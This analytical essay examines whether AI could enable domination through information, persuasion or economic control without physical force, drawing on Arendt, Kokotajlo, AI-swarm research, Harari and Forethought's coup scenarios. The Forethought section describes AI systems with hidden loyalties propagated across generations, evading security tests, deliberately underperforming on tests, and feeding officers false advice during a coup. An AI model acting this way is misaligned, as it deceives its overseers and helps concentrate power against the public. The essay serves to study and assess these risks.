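# Conflict and domination through AI without physical weapons

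## What conflict without physical force means and what is claimed for AI

Conflict without physical force means trying to make an opponent comply, or to take over their decisions, through information, money, trade, law or computer networks. Governments use these methods alongside war or instead of it, and political parties, companies and factions use them within a country. Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could make these methods powerful enough to decide a large conflict, or to bring a whole society under the control of a state, a small group or an AI system, with little or no use of weapons. Critics say these writers mistake influence for control. Both sides use "war", "power" and "control" loosely.

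### Kinetic and non-kinetic means

Military writers call an action "kinetic" if it works by physical force and "non-kinetic" if it works in some other way. The vocabulary is fairly recent. In Slate's *Birth of a Washington Word*, Timothy Noah noted the use of "kinetic" in Bob Woodward's *Bush at War*, where the US war cabinet wonders how long it can wait after September 11 before going "kinetic" against al-Qaeda. Noah called the word a retronym, a label like "acoustic guitar" that is needed only once an alternative exists. American officers adopted both terms, although neither was in official doctrine when NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, ran an article on the subject.

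An article from ALSSA, a US military centre that writes shared tactics for the armed services, distinguishes kinetic from non-kinetic actions by their physical mechanism. A kinetic action gets its effect from the force and energy of moving bodies, or from directed energy such as a laser beam. A non-kinetic action gets its effect without using either directly. Both kinds can kill, since the distinction concerns how an action works rather than how much harm it does.

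Information pressure might be a faked recording that reaches a president's advisers, who then base their advice on it. Economic pressure might mean that the only country making a vital component stops selling it to a rival until the rival changes a policy. Writers on trade call such a component a chokepoint because few control it and others cannot quickly replace it. Network pressure might mean that intruders enter the control computers of a fuel pipeline and stop the flow. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay on AI and international security, discusses both the faked recording and the pipeline. Dumbacher notes that an enemy could always have bombed a pipeline or a water plant, but bombing was harder and could signal the start of a wider war. Attackers have since gained access to computers at American targets of both kinds.

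Some cases are hard to classify. Stuxnet used computer code to slow the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, so its means were non-kinetic but its effect was on machinery. Dumbacher generalises from cases like this that advanced AI has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. She classes it with information technologies such as the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. Her condition seems right for sabotage, but it matters less for persuasion, where the only hardware an attacker needs is a phone the target already owns. Dumbacher herself expects AI's sharpest effect on international security to come through information.

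### What domination rests on

Whether non-kinetic means could ever be enough depends on what keeps a ruler in place. The sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote that "the ultimate kind of power is violence", and Jurgens (2015) observes in *When Power Runs Riot* that both ordinary citizens and political theorists have tended to share this view.

Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, the essay version of her book *On Violence*, rejected this answer and distinguished power from violence. In her usage, power arises when people act together, and it lasts as long as enough of them continue to support it. Violence depends on instruments, and good enough instruments can, up to a point, replace the numbers of people that power always requires. A robber with a gun, for example, gets instant obedience from people who don't support him. Arendt argued that no government has ever relied on violence alone.

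Arendt's main evidence is revolution. States have always been so much better armed than their citizens that improvements in weapons hardly change the odds, yet governments fall when soldiers and police stop obeying. In the Hungarian Revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals. Arendt read the trip as a sign that he could not simply command them and had to win their support with concessions. She argued that even the harshest rule she knew of depended on the support of others. A totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and slave masters, who were outnumbered by their slaves, relied on organised solidarity with one another.

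Admirers of non-violence sometimes leave out the other half of Arendt's argument, that violence can always destroy power, although it can never create it. She thought Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany.

The two halves of Arendt's argument have opposite implications for AI. If governments depend on opinion, anyone who can shape opinion on a large scale can change the basis of their power without a gun. Arendt saw something similar in majorities without legal limits, which can stifle dissent and produce a "consensus" hardly less coercive than violent suppression. But whoever wins by opinion alone remains vulnerable to anyone who still has tanks and crews willing to drive them. She allowed that one development could overturn her account, the arrival of robot soldiers, which might let one man with a push button destroy whomever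 he pleased. Robot soldiers use physical force, so they fall outside the subject proper, but they remain relevant because they would remove soldiers' power to refuse.

Arendt's claim that no gun can produce power follows partly from her defining power as support. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, a scholarly defence of her distinction, argues that power and violence are different concepts, however often they are mixed in practice. Two cases that matter a great deal for AI still fit the distinction badly. Support won through deception is hard to call consent, and a town that obeys the one firm controlling its food has neither consented nor faced violence. An older account, which Arendt attributes to Marx, fits the town better. In that account, a ruling class drew its power from its role in production and did not rely on violence.

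*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power into five kinds, citing Arendt among others for the consent-based and physical ones. It also treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and businesses. It counts a system as an actor if others must adjust to its outputs and cannot easily avoid them, and it does not claim that AI systems are persons.

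| Kind of power | What it consists of | How AI systems might come to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Allocating or withholding resources, capital and labour | Automated purchasing, markets of AI agents |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and what passes for fact | Synthetic data, inference from large datasets |
| Narrative | Shaping how people interpret facts, and so what they think and do | Ranking of feeds, synthetic media, AI companions |
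| Authoritative | Commanding through recognised legitimacy | Decisions that people delegate to AI systems |
| Physical | Using or threatening force, controlling movement and space | Robotics, control of connected machinery |

Of the five kinds of power, only the physical kind needs force. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues judge that AI's power is most evident today in the epistemic and narrative kinds. They argue that epistemic power contributes to the others, since whoever holds the data gains an advantage in markets, in setting the political agenda and in choosing military targets. Two of their observations weaken the stronger claims for AI. They expect states to regain dominance in the physical domain during a crisis. They also describe the legitimacy of AI systems as borrowed and brittle, citing a British government algorithm that marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools in 2020 and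 that ministers dropped after a public outcry. The five kinds are useful for classifying power, but they do not measure how much of any kind an AI system has, and the scheme assumes liberal democracies with market economies.

### Three contests

Arguments about AI and domination slide easily between three different contests, and the people with the weapons stand in a different place in each.

A state under pressure from another still has its army and can answer a cyberattack or an embargo with bombs. Winning without force therefore means making an opponent give way while it could still fight. Military writers call the part of this contest that targets how opponents perceive and decide "cognitive warfare".

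A small group, such as a government faction, a party or a company, might act against its own society by using AI to take control of decisions until nobody else can check it. The literature calls this power concentration. The weapons belong to the state that the group hopes to capture, and the group needs soldiers, police, judges and civil servants to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. Arendt's argument fits this kind of conflict most closely.

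When an AI system acts against people, it pursues ends that its operators did not intend. It starts with no weapons and often no body, and it can act only through connected machines or people who follow its outputs. Its human opponents own the buildings and the power supply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which examines how AI could lead to catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail, answers the objection that "AI has no body" by pointing to these channels. It adds that research on AI systems using software tools shows particular abilities under test conditions, which is far from reliable operation of critical infrastructure.

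People could also lose influence without any attacker. In gradual disempowerment, this happens in small steps as AI takes over work, culture and government, and nobody plans the result. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this possibility by distinguishing harm that an AI system drives, harm that a person commits with AI's help, and harm that arises from interactions among institutions, incentives and machines.

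Evidence from one kind of contest transfers poorly to another. An experiment in which AI-written messages shift voters' views on a tax is relevant to whether a foreign power could influence an election. It is almost irrelevant to whether a general would obey an unlawful order, and even less relevant to whether engineers would leave a misbehaving system running.

### Three claims of rising strength

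The most modest claim is that AI reduces the money or time needed to apply existing forms of pressure. Supporting it requires comparing the same task with and without AI, such as the cost of a thousand persuasive messages or the hours a skilled intruder needs to break into a network. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on such a baseline for every claim that AI amplifies a person's abilities, because an improvement is meaningless without one. These savings do not necessarily favor attackers, since defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses, expose forgeries and answer propaganda.

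A stronger claim is that AI changes who wins. Evidence for this has to cover the opponent's response as well as the attacker's gain, and follow the conflict through to an outcome such as an election, a concession or a change of government. It also has to include a credible account of what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult to give even for past conflicts whose outcomes are known.

The boldest claim is that AI makes domination possible with no force at all. This could mean that a group needs no force of its own, or that its domination never depends on anyone's force. Many scenarios that writers describe as bloodless show only that the first might be possible. In these scenarios, a group wins over a government by persuasion and inherits its police, so the group's orders are then backed by force even if no officer ever draws a weapon. Domination that never depends on anyone's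 force would be much stranger and much harder to establish.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard of proof for claims on this scale. Each step in a pathway to disaster needs its own argument, and evidence for one step does not establish the whole pathway. For example, if domination requires four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole pathway has a 1 in 16 chance. Overwhelming proof of the first step would raise that only to 1 in 8.

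They also show how easily a count of risks can miss domination without force. Let *E* be a permanent loss for humanity, which may mean extinction, irreversible collapse or the permanent loss of human influence. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let *Q* be the chance of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

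Quiet domination belongs mostly in the last term, since it may involve no catastrophe. Anyone who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance of failing to recover from it treats that term as zero, perhaps without noticing. The formula follows from the rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for it.

Anyone who claims that domination is possible without force has to explain how influence becomes control. Changing people's opinions is influence, and it becomes control when they can no longer refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way this could happen, in which people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, lose the practical ability to challenge those decisions, and finally lose the means of taking them back. They stress that delegation alone is weak evidence of control, since people delegate all the time and keep the right to change their minds.

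Anyone making the claim must also explain why correction fails. Societies have elections, courts, newspapers, rival firms and, for AI systems, an off switch. To stop a harmful process, someone must notice it, trace it to its source, and have the authority to act, a way to isolate the parts involved and something to fall back on. When no one uses force, dependence is probably the biggest obstacle. An organisation may keep both the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but doing so may cause too much harm because hospitals, payments or supplies run on it.

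Arendt's essay adds the question of what happens when those who hold the weapons refuse to comply. A writer who claims that AI could dominate a society can answer in only a few ways. The armed forces might not notice in time, might sincerely agree with the new order, or might depend on it for pay, fuel and communications. Machines might also have replaced them, but then the domination would rely on physical force. An account that skips this question describes influence, however large, rather than domination.

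Sienicki and Sienicki wrote this standard for permanent losses, but nobody can prove in advance that a loss will be permanent. Twenty years under a faction that nobody could remove would not meet their standard, yet it would still be domination in any ordinary sense. It makes sense here to keep their demand for evidence at every step and relax the demand for permanence.

### The kinds of evidence

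Sienicki and Sienicki rank claims by how far they are from observation. The ranking starts with mechanisms that people have seen at work, moves to plausible extrapolations, and ends with final outcomes that nobody has seen. The available evidence is spread unevenly across that range.

History is the only source of complete cases, including how the opponent responded and how the conflict ended. It can show that blockades, propaganda or debt have broken governments, and how often they have failed to. It cannot show what AI adds, and in many cases the threat of military force makes it hard to attribute the result to these methods alone.

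Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate cause and effect. In a typical persuasion study, some people read or talk to an AI system while a control group does not. Researchers then measure both groups' attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference is the persuasive effect. This measures how much a message changed people's attitudes under test conditions, which rarely include a rival message, a suspicious audience and a year's delay, all of which a real campaign would face.

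Real campaigns and trade measures show what governments, criminals and companies do with these tools. However, the record overrepresents detected operations, and investigators can usually count fake accounts or blocked shipments more easily than they can measure their effects.

Scenario exercises, in which experts write or act out a possible future, can expose a missing step or a reaction that planners overlooked. The result depends on the assumptions and on who plays, so a takeover that succeeds in an exercise is a hypothesis about the real world. Expert surveys record what informed people believe and how widely they disagree. They are most reliable when respondents have made similar forecasts before and learned how those turned out, but no such track record exists for domination without force.

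## Arguments that control of information could be enough

If governments rest on opinion, as Arendt held, then anyone who could produce opinion on demand might not need an army. Several writers argue that AI could make this possible, but they differ over what an aspiring ruler would have to control: what individuals believe, what people think others believe, the firms that supply persuasive AI, or the institutions that depend on written words. The most detailed account of how a small group could seize a state combines several of these, and it also shows where soldiers or robots would still be needed.

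### Beliefs that software keeps in place

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then working on AI risk at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued that persuasion software could cost people control of their future before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. He had in mind programs that test messages on audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise a human persuader on what to write next. Weak versions of most of these already existed. His argument has five premises:

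1. Persuasion tools improve with data and better language models, and they do not need general intelligence.
2. They may improve faster than people's defences against them.
3. Ideological groups will use the tools on outsiders, to recruit them, and on their own members, to keep them loyal.
4. Some groups will have better tools than others, since size brings money and data.
5. The world will therefore move towards fewer, stronger ideologies, whose followers rarely leave and are probably wrong about some important things.

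Conclusion: people could lose the ability to change course, even though no AI system involved has general intelligence or goals of its own.

Kokotajlo's main argument for the second premise was the speed of feedback. Earlier propagandists learned slowly, if at all, which messages worked, while software can learn from millions of conversations with similar people. He thought small gains would matter too, such as an idea that spreads 10% faster. With that advantage at every round of sharing, the idea would have about 2.6 times as many copies after ten rounds as a rival that started level, as long as the rival had no such tool and the audience did not run out. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, so he predicted a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, which means making AI systems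 pursue the goals people intend.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, especially the claim that groups will use the tools on themselves. If they used them only on outsiders, one human faction would be beating another with better propaganda, which is nothing new. Self-use would let software determine what a group wants. Kokotajlo illustrated this with a scenario in which some people, as a joke, program a tool to argue for filling the world with paperclips, try it on themselves, and are persuaded. While still enthusiastic, they decide to keep using the tool so that the effect never wears off, and they set out to conquer everyone else. He called this scenario extremely unrealistic, but he did expect believers to use such tools to become more faithful to whatever they already believed.

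Kokotajlo had described this as a form of AI takeover, and a reader objected to the term in the comments. The reader thought Kokotajlo had shown that persuasion tools could make catastrophes more likely or help some humans concentrate power, but could not see why a system without goals would want to take over anything. Kokotajlo replied that the wording had been a mistake, though he still thought the case could count as a strange kind of takeover, since AI systems would be telling people what to do. His concern was the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and a takeover by machines is only one way to reach it. The reader was right about the term, because the result is power concentration if a faction directs the tools and closer to gradual disempowerment if nobody does.

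In the paperclip story, humans supply the physical force as well as the planning. Kokotajlo's answer to Arendt's question about the people who hold the weapons is therefore that they have become believers. But this means his argument is about how persuasion could recruit an army, which would still do the conquering.

The main reply is that rivals can use the same tools. Kokotajlo conceded that if every ideology had equally powerful tools, the balance between them might not change. Some evidence suggests that the tools could be nearly equal. A research summary from Bocconi University reports an estimate that models ten times larger than the 300-billion-parameter models of the time might gain less than one point in persuasive power. If that is right, a group with a cheap model could persuade people almost as well as a group with the best one.

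The reply fails if the advantage comes from something harder to copy than size, most likely private data. Kokotajlo expected a community's chat logs to become more valuable, because the community could use them to keep its members and an enemy who obtained them could use them to draw those members away. The reply also does not help if the tools are better at keeping members than at winning converts, because equal access then makes every camp more closed. The reader who objected to "takeover" raised this possibility too, and Kokotajlo accepted it. A country of closed camps would find it hard to agree on anything, but no camp would rule the others.

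Another reader doubted that persuasion could make a population adopt beliefs foreign to it. The reader argued that in any contest somebody gains by promoting ideas that people already find attractive, so we should expect familiar ideas to win and the paperclip party to lose. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclip party but was less sure about the general point, because technology might change faster than ideas can adapt to it.

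### Faked agreement

People also judge an idea by who else seems to hold it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper with 22 authors that the journal Science published in 2026, argue that AI could exploit this habit. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same text on a schedule, and detectors caught them because independent people rarely behave so alike. The argument goes like this:

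1. People update their opinions by looking at what their peers seem to think, more than by weighing evidence.
2. One operator can run thousands of AI personas that look independent of each other.
3. When the personas make the same point in many separate communities, members will take it for broad agreement.
4. Some members will change their minds and repeat the point, adding real voices to the fake ones.

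Conclusion: the operator can steer public opinion, and few people will notice.

The average of many people's guesses can beat an expert's, but only if the guesses are independent. Fake accounts do damage by removing that independence. A thousand accounts run by one operator express one opinion, and a reader who counts them as a thousand people gives that opinion far too much weight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies this argument to Africa, describes how an operator could combine names, profile pictures, regional references, religious symbols and political memories until a persona looked like a member of a particular community. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario, not an observed one.

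Premise 3 is the doubtful one, because a persona that nobody reads or trusts cannot fake anything. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, when 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as a sign that human-run operations are slow and costly, and say AI could remove those limits. A sceptic could instead conclude that the operation failed to reach people, which more content would not solve. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues more generally that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper without giving its makers new capabilities. Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, think the combination of scale, variety and quick adaptation would do things no troll farm could match in speed or cost. They also say the harms depend on the platform, and are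 most likely on those that reward coordinated posting and care little about who is behind it.

The most common reason to doubt that control of information could be enough is that attention is scarce. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, which one of the two wrote for Transformer, explains that people hold political views firmly and are sceptical of political messages, and that every message competes with many others for attention. This evidence is about 2024, so it counts more against the influence of a flood of easily produced content than against that of agents that persist and coordinate.

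Scarce attention would stop mattering only if the personas were already inside the groups where people spend their attention. Schroeder and colleagues have this in mind when they stress an around-the-clock presence over long periods. A persona that has spent a year giving useful advice in a local parents' group does not need to go viral to be heard there. Whether members would come to trust it as they trust each other is an empirical question, and the answer matters more than how many personas an operator can afford.

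The other obstacle is the platform companies, which decide who gets an account and what the ranking system shows. This protection fails if the companies profit from fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that inauthentic accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often cannot tell a good bot from a person and so do not leave in protest. Because a platform that drives its users away loses its business, they expect companies to keep fake activity at a tolerable level without eliminating it. Their argument becomes much stronger if the owner of a large platform supports the operator.

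Schroeder and colleagues also ask why well-meaning groups could not fight back with swarms of their own. They answer that outrage and fear spread better than careful messages, and that honest groups cannot use deception or impersonation, the methods that make malicious swarms work. This is a good answer when an honest side faces a dishonest one, but two dishonest rivals can run swarms against each other without this handicap. People would then see several fake majorities at once and might stop believing in any of them. Some attackers might welcome that, but a public that ignores everyone would ignore them too, so the result is much more useful for blocking a decision than for ruling.

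In the extreme case, the AI swarm spreads doubt about courts and electoral commissions until the public will accept "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. Influence comes closest to control in this case, but it still requires someone in office who can declare the emergency and police who will enforce it.

### Power for the supplier

Suppose the rivals do match each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, argue that power could still concentrate, in the hands of whoever makes the tools:

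1. Many public decisions go to the side that persuades better.
2. In written conversation, AI now persuades better than skilled people, so every side has a reason to use it.
3. A few companies build and control the best systems, and they can decide which positions the systems will argue for.

Conclusion: influence could pass to these suppliers even when all users have equal access.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the more obvious danger that rich campaigns and governments would get the best systems first. They allow that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with better-funded opponents. The supplier argument is more interesting because it starts from the symmetry reply. If both candidates in an election rely on the same model, and the model argues a little better for one of them, equal access does not protect the other.

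The argument depends on premise 3 and also assumes that users would not notice the tilt. The experiments tested something similar, and the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt they had been lied to. But a company's bias would be easier to catch than a single false claim, because anyone can give the system the same request for both sides and compare the results. That check gets harder if the system adapts its answers to each user, since testers would not see what a given voter sees.

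The difficulty of getting people's attention protects them less from chatbots than from swarms. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company that wanted to influence these users would not have to find them or get past a platform's checks, because they come to it. Competition between suppliers is a better protection, but it would fail if one company had most of the users, or if several companies favoured the same side because they answered to the same government or wanted the same law.

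Stable attitudes are a more serious obstacle. Persuasive effects on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and the conversations that produced them lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Stable attitudes would stop protecting people only if repeated conversations renewed the effect or built on it, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition does either. If it does, the supplier of an everyday assistant is better placed to benefit than any political campaign, because the assistant can repeat the conversations far more often.

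### Institutions that consist of words

The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further than any of these writers. In an essay for The Economist, Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, starts from the idea that human institutions exist because people share stories about them. Human rights are not in our DNA, and most money is only data in computers, which has value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them. His argument can take this form:

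1. Law, money and religion are products of language.
2. AI is learning to use language better than the average person.
3. Whoever uses language best will come to shape what people make from it.

Conclusion: AI could take control of human culture and its institutions without using physical means.

Harari describes two ways this could happen. AI systems could form what feel like close relationships with millions of people and use that intimacy to change their opinions. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that a chatbot was sentient. Harari thinks the claim was probably false but finds it telling that Lemoine risked his job for a chatbot. People might also come to rely on a single AI adviser for news, shopping and everything else, as if it were an oracle.

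The argument depends on premise 3, which looks like its weakest part. Harari stated it most baldly at Davos in January 2026, when, according to All Israel News, he said, "If laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system." But a law also needs a parliament to pass it, and judges and police to apply it. An AI system could draft a perfect statute and nobody would have to obey it. People accept a banknote or a court order because of who issued it, so skill with language gives access to these institutions only if the people in charge hand over the power to issue such documents.

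Harari's later interviews come closer to explaining why control of information could be enough. Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reports that he calls AI systems "bureaucratic natives", at home in an office in a way that humans never were. He expects them to take over finance and administration and make both too complicated for people to understand. People would then be like cows, whose lives depend on markets they know nothing about. In Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he calls it almost inevitable that people will give AI control of finance, because it will understand the economy in more detail than any person could.

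In this version, the AI barely needs to persuade anyone. People delegate to it because it does the job better, and later find they cannot check its work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same route from delegation to dependence, but Harari leaves out a step. A government that did not understand its financial system could still order the banks to switch the AI off, though this would do great harm. His conclusion holds only if the harm would be so great that no government would give that order.

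The obvious objection to the argument about intimacy is that people's attitudes are stable. This objection is weakest on questions where people have no settled view, such as a new tax scheme or an unfamiliar candidate for judge, because a trusted adviser's opinion may be the only one they hear. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers and note that an existing relationship can make messages unusually effective. If people come to regard an AI as a friend, it might gain that advantage too. However, Harari himself expects AI systems to fight each other for people's affections, and an AI that people consult as an oracle is powerful only while most of them consult the same one.

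### Three routes to a coup

The research group Forethought tries to say exactly how a small group could go from superior AI to control of a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI far beyond the systems of its time, better than the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It starts from the same observation as Arendt:

1. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
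2. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs, and could outperform experts at the skills that help someone seize power.
3. A few people could gain control of such AI through singular loyalty, secret loyalty or exclusive access.

Conclusion: a small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy.

Singular loyalty means that an institution's AI workforce openly obeys its leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a government that buys military robots in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey. In a civil service, loyal AI would replace the officials who might refuse an order or leak it. Part of the problem already exists. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and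 Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems used in countries from the United States to China and finds that centralised systems under executive control often escape formal oversight.

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company might replace the staff with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same to the one after. An army might eventually buy their descendants. Forethought judged that any such deception in 2025 was basic and easy to discover. It would become a serious danger if AI systems did most of the development work, leaving few humans to notice, and if outside auditors had much weaker AI than the company they were checking.

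Exclusive access means that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress at the leading company and government centralisation to reduce the number of top developers. Senior figures at each developer could demand unrestricted access to systems that their own employees cannot use. This route does not require AI to be deployed throughout the army or government, so it is the most relevant to domination by information alone.

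Forethought describes several paths from these starting points to power. The table shows which steps need only persuasion, strategy or hacking and which still need physical force.

| Path | Steps that need no physical force | Steps that need soldiers or robots |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one leader | Winning approval for a command structure that puts the leader first | Robots carry out the coup |
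| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Passing the loyalty down through generations of AI and getting past security tests | Robots carry out the coup |
| Plotters hack military AI | Finding flaws that many systems share | Hijacked robots impose control |
| Plotters build a secret army | Designing weapons, raising money | Factories make drones, which overpower the state |
| An elected leader removes the checks on their power | Winning elections, finding legal loopholes, prosecuting opponents, staging a cyberattack and blaming a foreign country | Police and soldiers obey, or stand aside, when the leader dissolves the legislature |
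| Officers use false advice | Hacking the AI adviser that the rest of the army uses, so that it presents the coup as already won | A few officers and their troops seize government buildings |

Four of the six paths replace human soldiers with machines, so they confirm Arendt's point about robot soldiers and do not show that control of information could be enough. The elected leader gets furthest without force, but soldiers or police still have to decide what to do when the legislature is shut down. In Forethought's scenario, the leader by then has so much influence over the public, and so few effective opponents, that nobody meaningfully resists.

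All of this depends on premise 3. Forethought agrees with the symmetry reply that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, so it recommends sharing advanced AI with the legislature, auditors and, where it is safe, the public. The reply would fail only if the group had a lead that lasted long enough to use and that others did not know about, and Forethought thinks both are possible. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI starts to speed up its own development, a lead of months could be a very large advantage. A secretly loyal system could also do badly on tests on purpose so that outsiders underestimated it.

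False advice avoids the other objections in a way that mass propaganda cannot. Officers rarely join or resist a coup on political conviction alone. They also guess what other officers will do, and a coup that looks certain to succeed meets less opposition. The plotters therefore need only mislead officers about the facts on one confused night, without changing their politics, so stable attitudes offer little defence. The plotters also don't have to compete for attention, because the officers are asking the adviser what to do.

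For this to work, most of the army would have to depend on one AI adviser, and officers could have no other way to find out what was happening. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, but that alone would not prevent such dependence. In its scenario the army has several suppliers, and most personnel still use the same adviser because it is more capable than the others. The plotters may find it harder to cut officers off from other sources of news. Two commanders who know each other's voices could discover in a minute by telephone that neither supports the coup, unless the plotters controlled the telephones and could fake the voices.

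## Arguments that economic control could be enough

Arendt attributed to Marx the view that a ruling class's power comes from its role in production and does not depend on violence. Two recent arguments apply a similar idea to AI. The first is that a country or company could grow so much faster than everyone else that it ended up with most of the world's output, without taking anything by force. The second is that governments and firms could stop needing people's work and money, and would then have little reason to care what people want.

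### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose AI speeds up growth in one country only. The country starts with 25% of world output and grows 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows 3%. Each year the ratio of its output to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The ratio starts at 1 to 3. A country with 90% of world output has a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times higher, and it takes about 14 years of multiplying by 1.26 to get there. If *s* is the starting share, *S* the target share, *g* the leader's growth rate and *h* everyone else's, the number of years is:

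*t* = ln[ *S*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *S*)) ] / ln[ (1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*) ]

The table gives the result for three pairs of growth rates, always starting from 25%.

| Leader's growth per year | Growth elsewhere per year | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 | 87 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 | 71 |

These figures are hypothetical. China grew at roughly 10% a year during its fastest three decades, and no large economy has come near 30% for long. After 14 years at 3% growth, the other countries in the example produce about 50% more than at the start, while the leader produces about 40 times its starting output.

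The formula assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts. Tom Davidson gives a reason why it might in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then speed up over time, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with this equation, where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant:

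*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one country starts out twice as large as another, it will be six times as large when the smaller has grown by two thirds, and 51 times as large when the smaller has almost doubled. The equation also predicts infinite output at a finite date, so it can only describe a limited period. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

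Trade complicates the argument because countries that trade share in each other's growth. A country with 25% of world output that stopped trading with the rest would be competing with a bloc that had the other 75%, and it would fall behind. Davidson therefore thinks the leader needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. It could then refuse any deal that would let the others keep up.

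He considers it plausible that the United States could get there. According to the notes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from 25% to 72%. The precedent is loose because Britain started from a very small share, took four centuries, and had a navy and an empire for much of that time.

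A group of allies could also start with just over half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left. Its members would also have reason to be wary of each other, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. He adds that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a faction from breaking away, though a government would presumably do that with laws and police.

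### Bottlenecks and copying

An economy that grows 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. Its mines, power stations and factories must roughly keep pace, unless it learns to produce much more with the same equipment. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, because the total amount of AI thinking grows far faster than the number of human researchers. But they expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and point out that human decisions and institutional timetables are hard to speed up.

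Davidson's calculation for a single company shows how much depends on how fast it can expand its equipment and buildings. He imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of equipment and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its equipment every month to overtake the rest of the world, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that such equipment would double about once a year after AGI, and at that speed overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He later decided that the clock should start after AI had finished a rapid phase of improving its own software, which makes faster doubling more plausible. In the LessWrong discussion he still bet against the company, though with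 less confidence than before.

No country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on many specialised steps in different countries, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the United States would have to reinvent if trade stopped. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He expects a leading country to reduce its trade gradually, or to use its strong position to negotiate better terms. A country that expected its economy to double every year might accept a short slump to gain permanent dominance.

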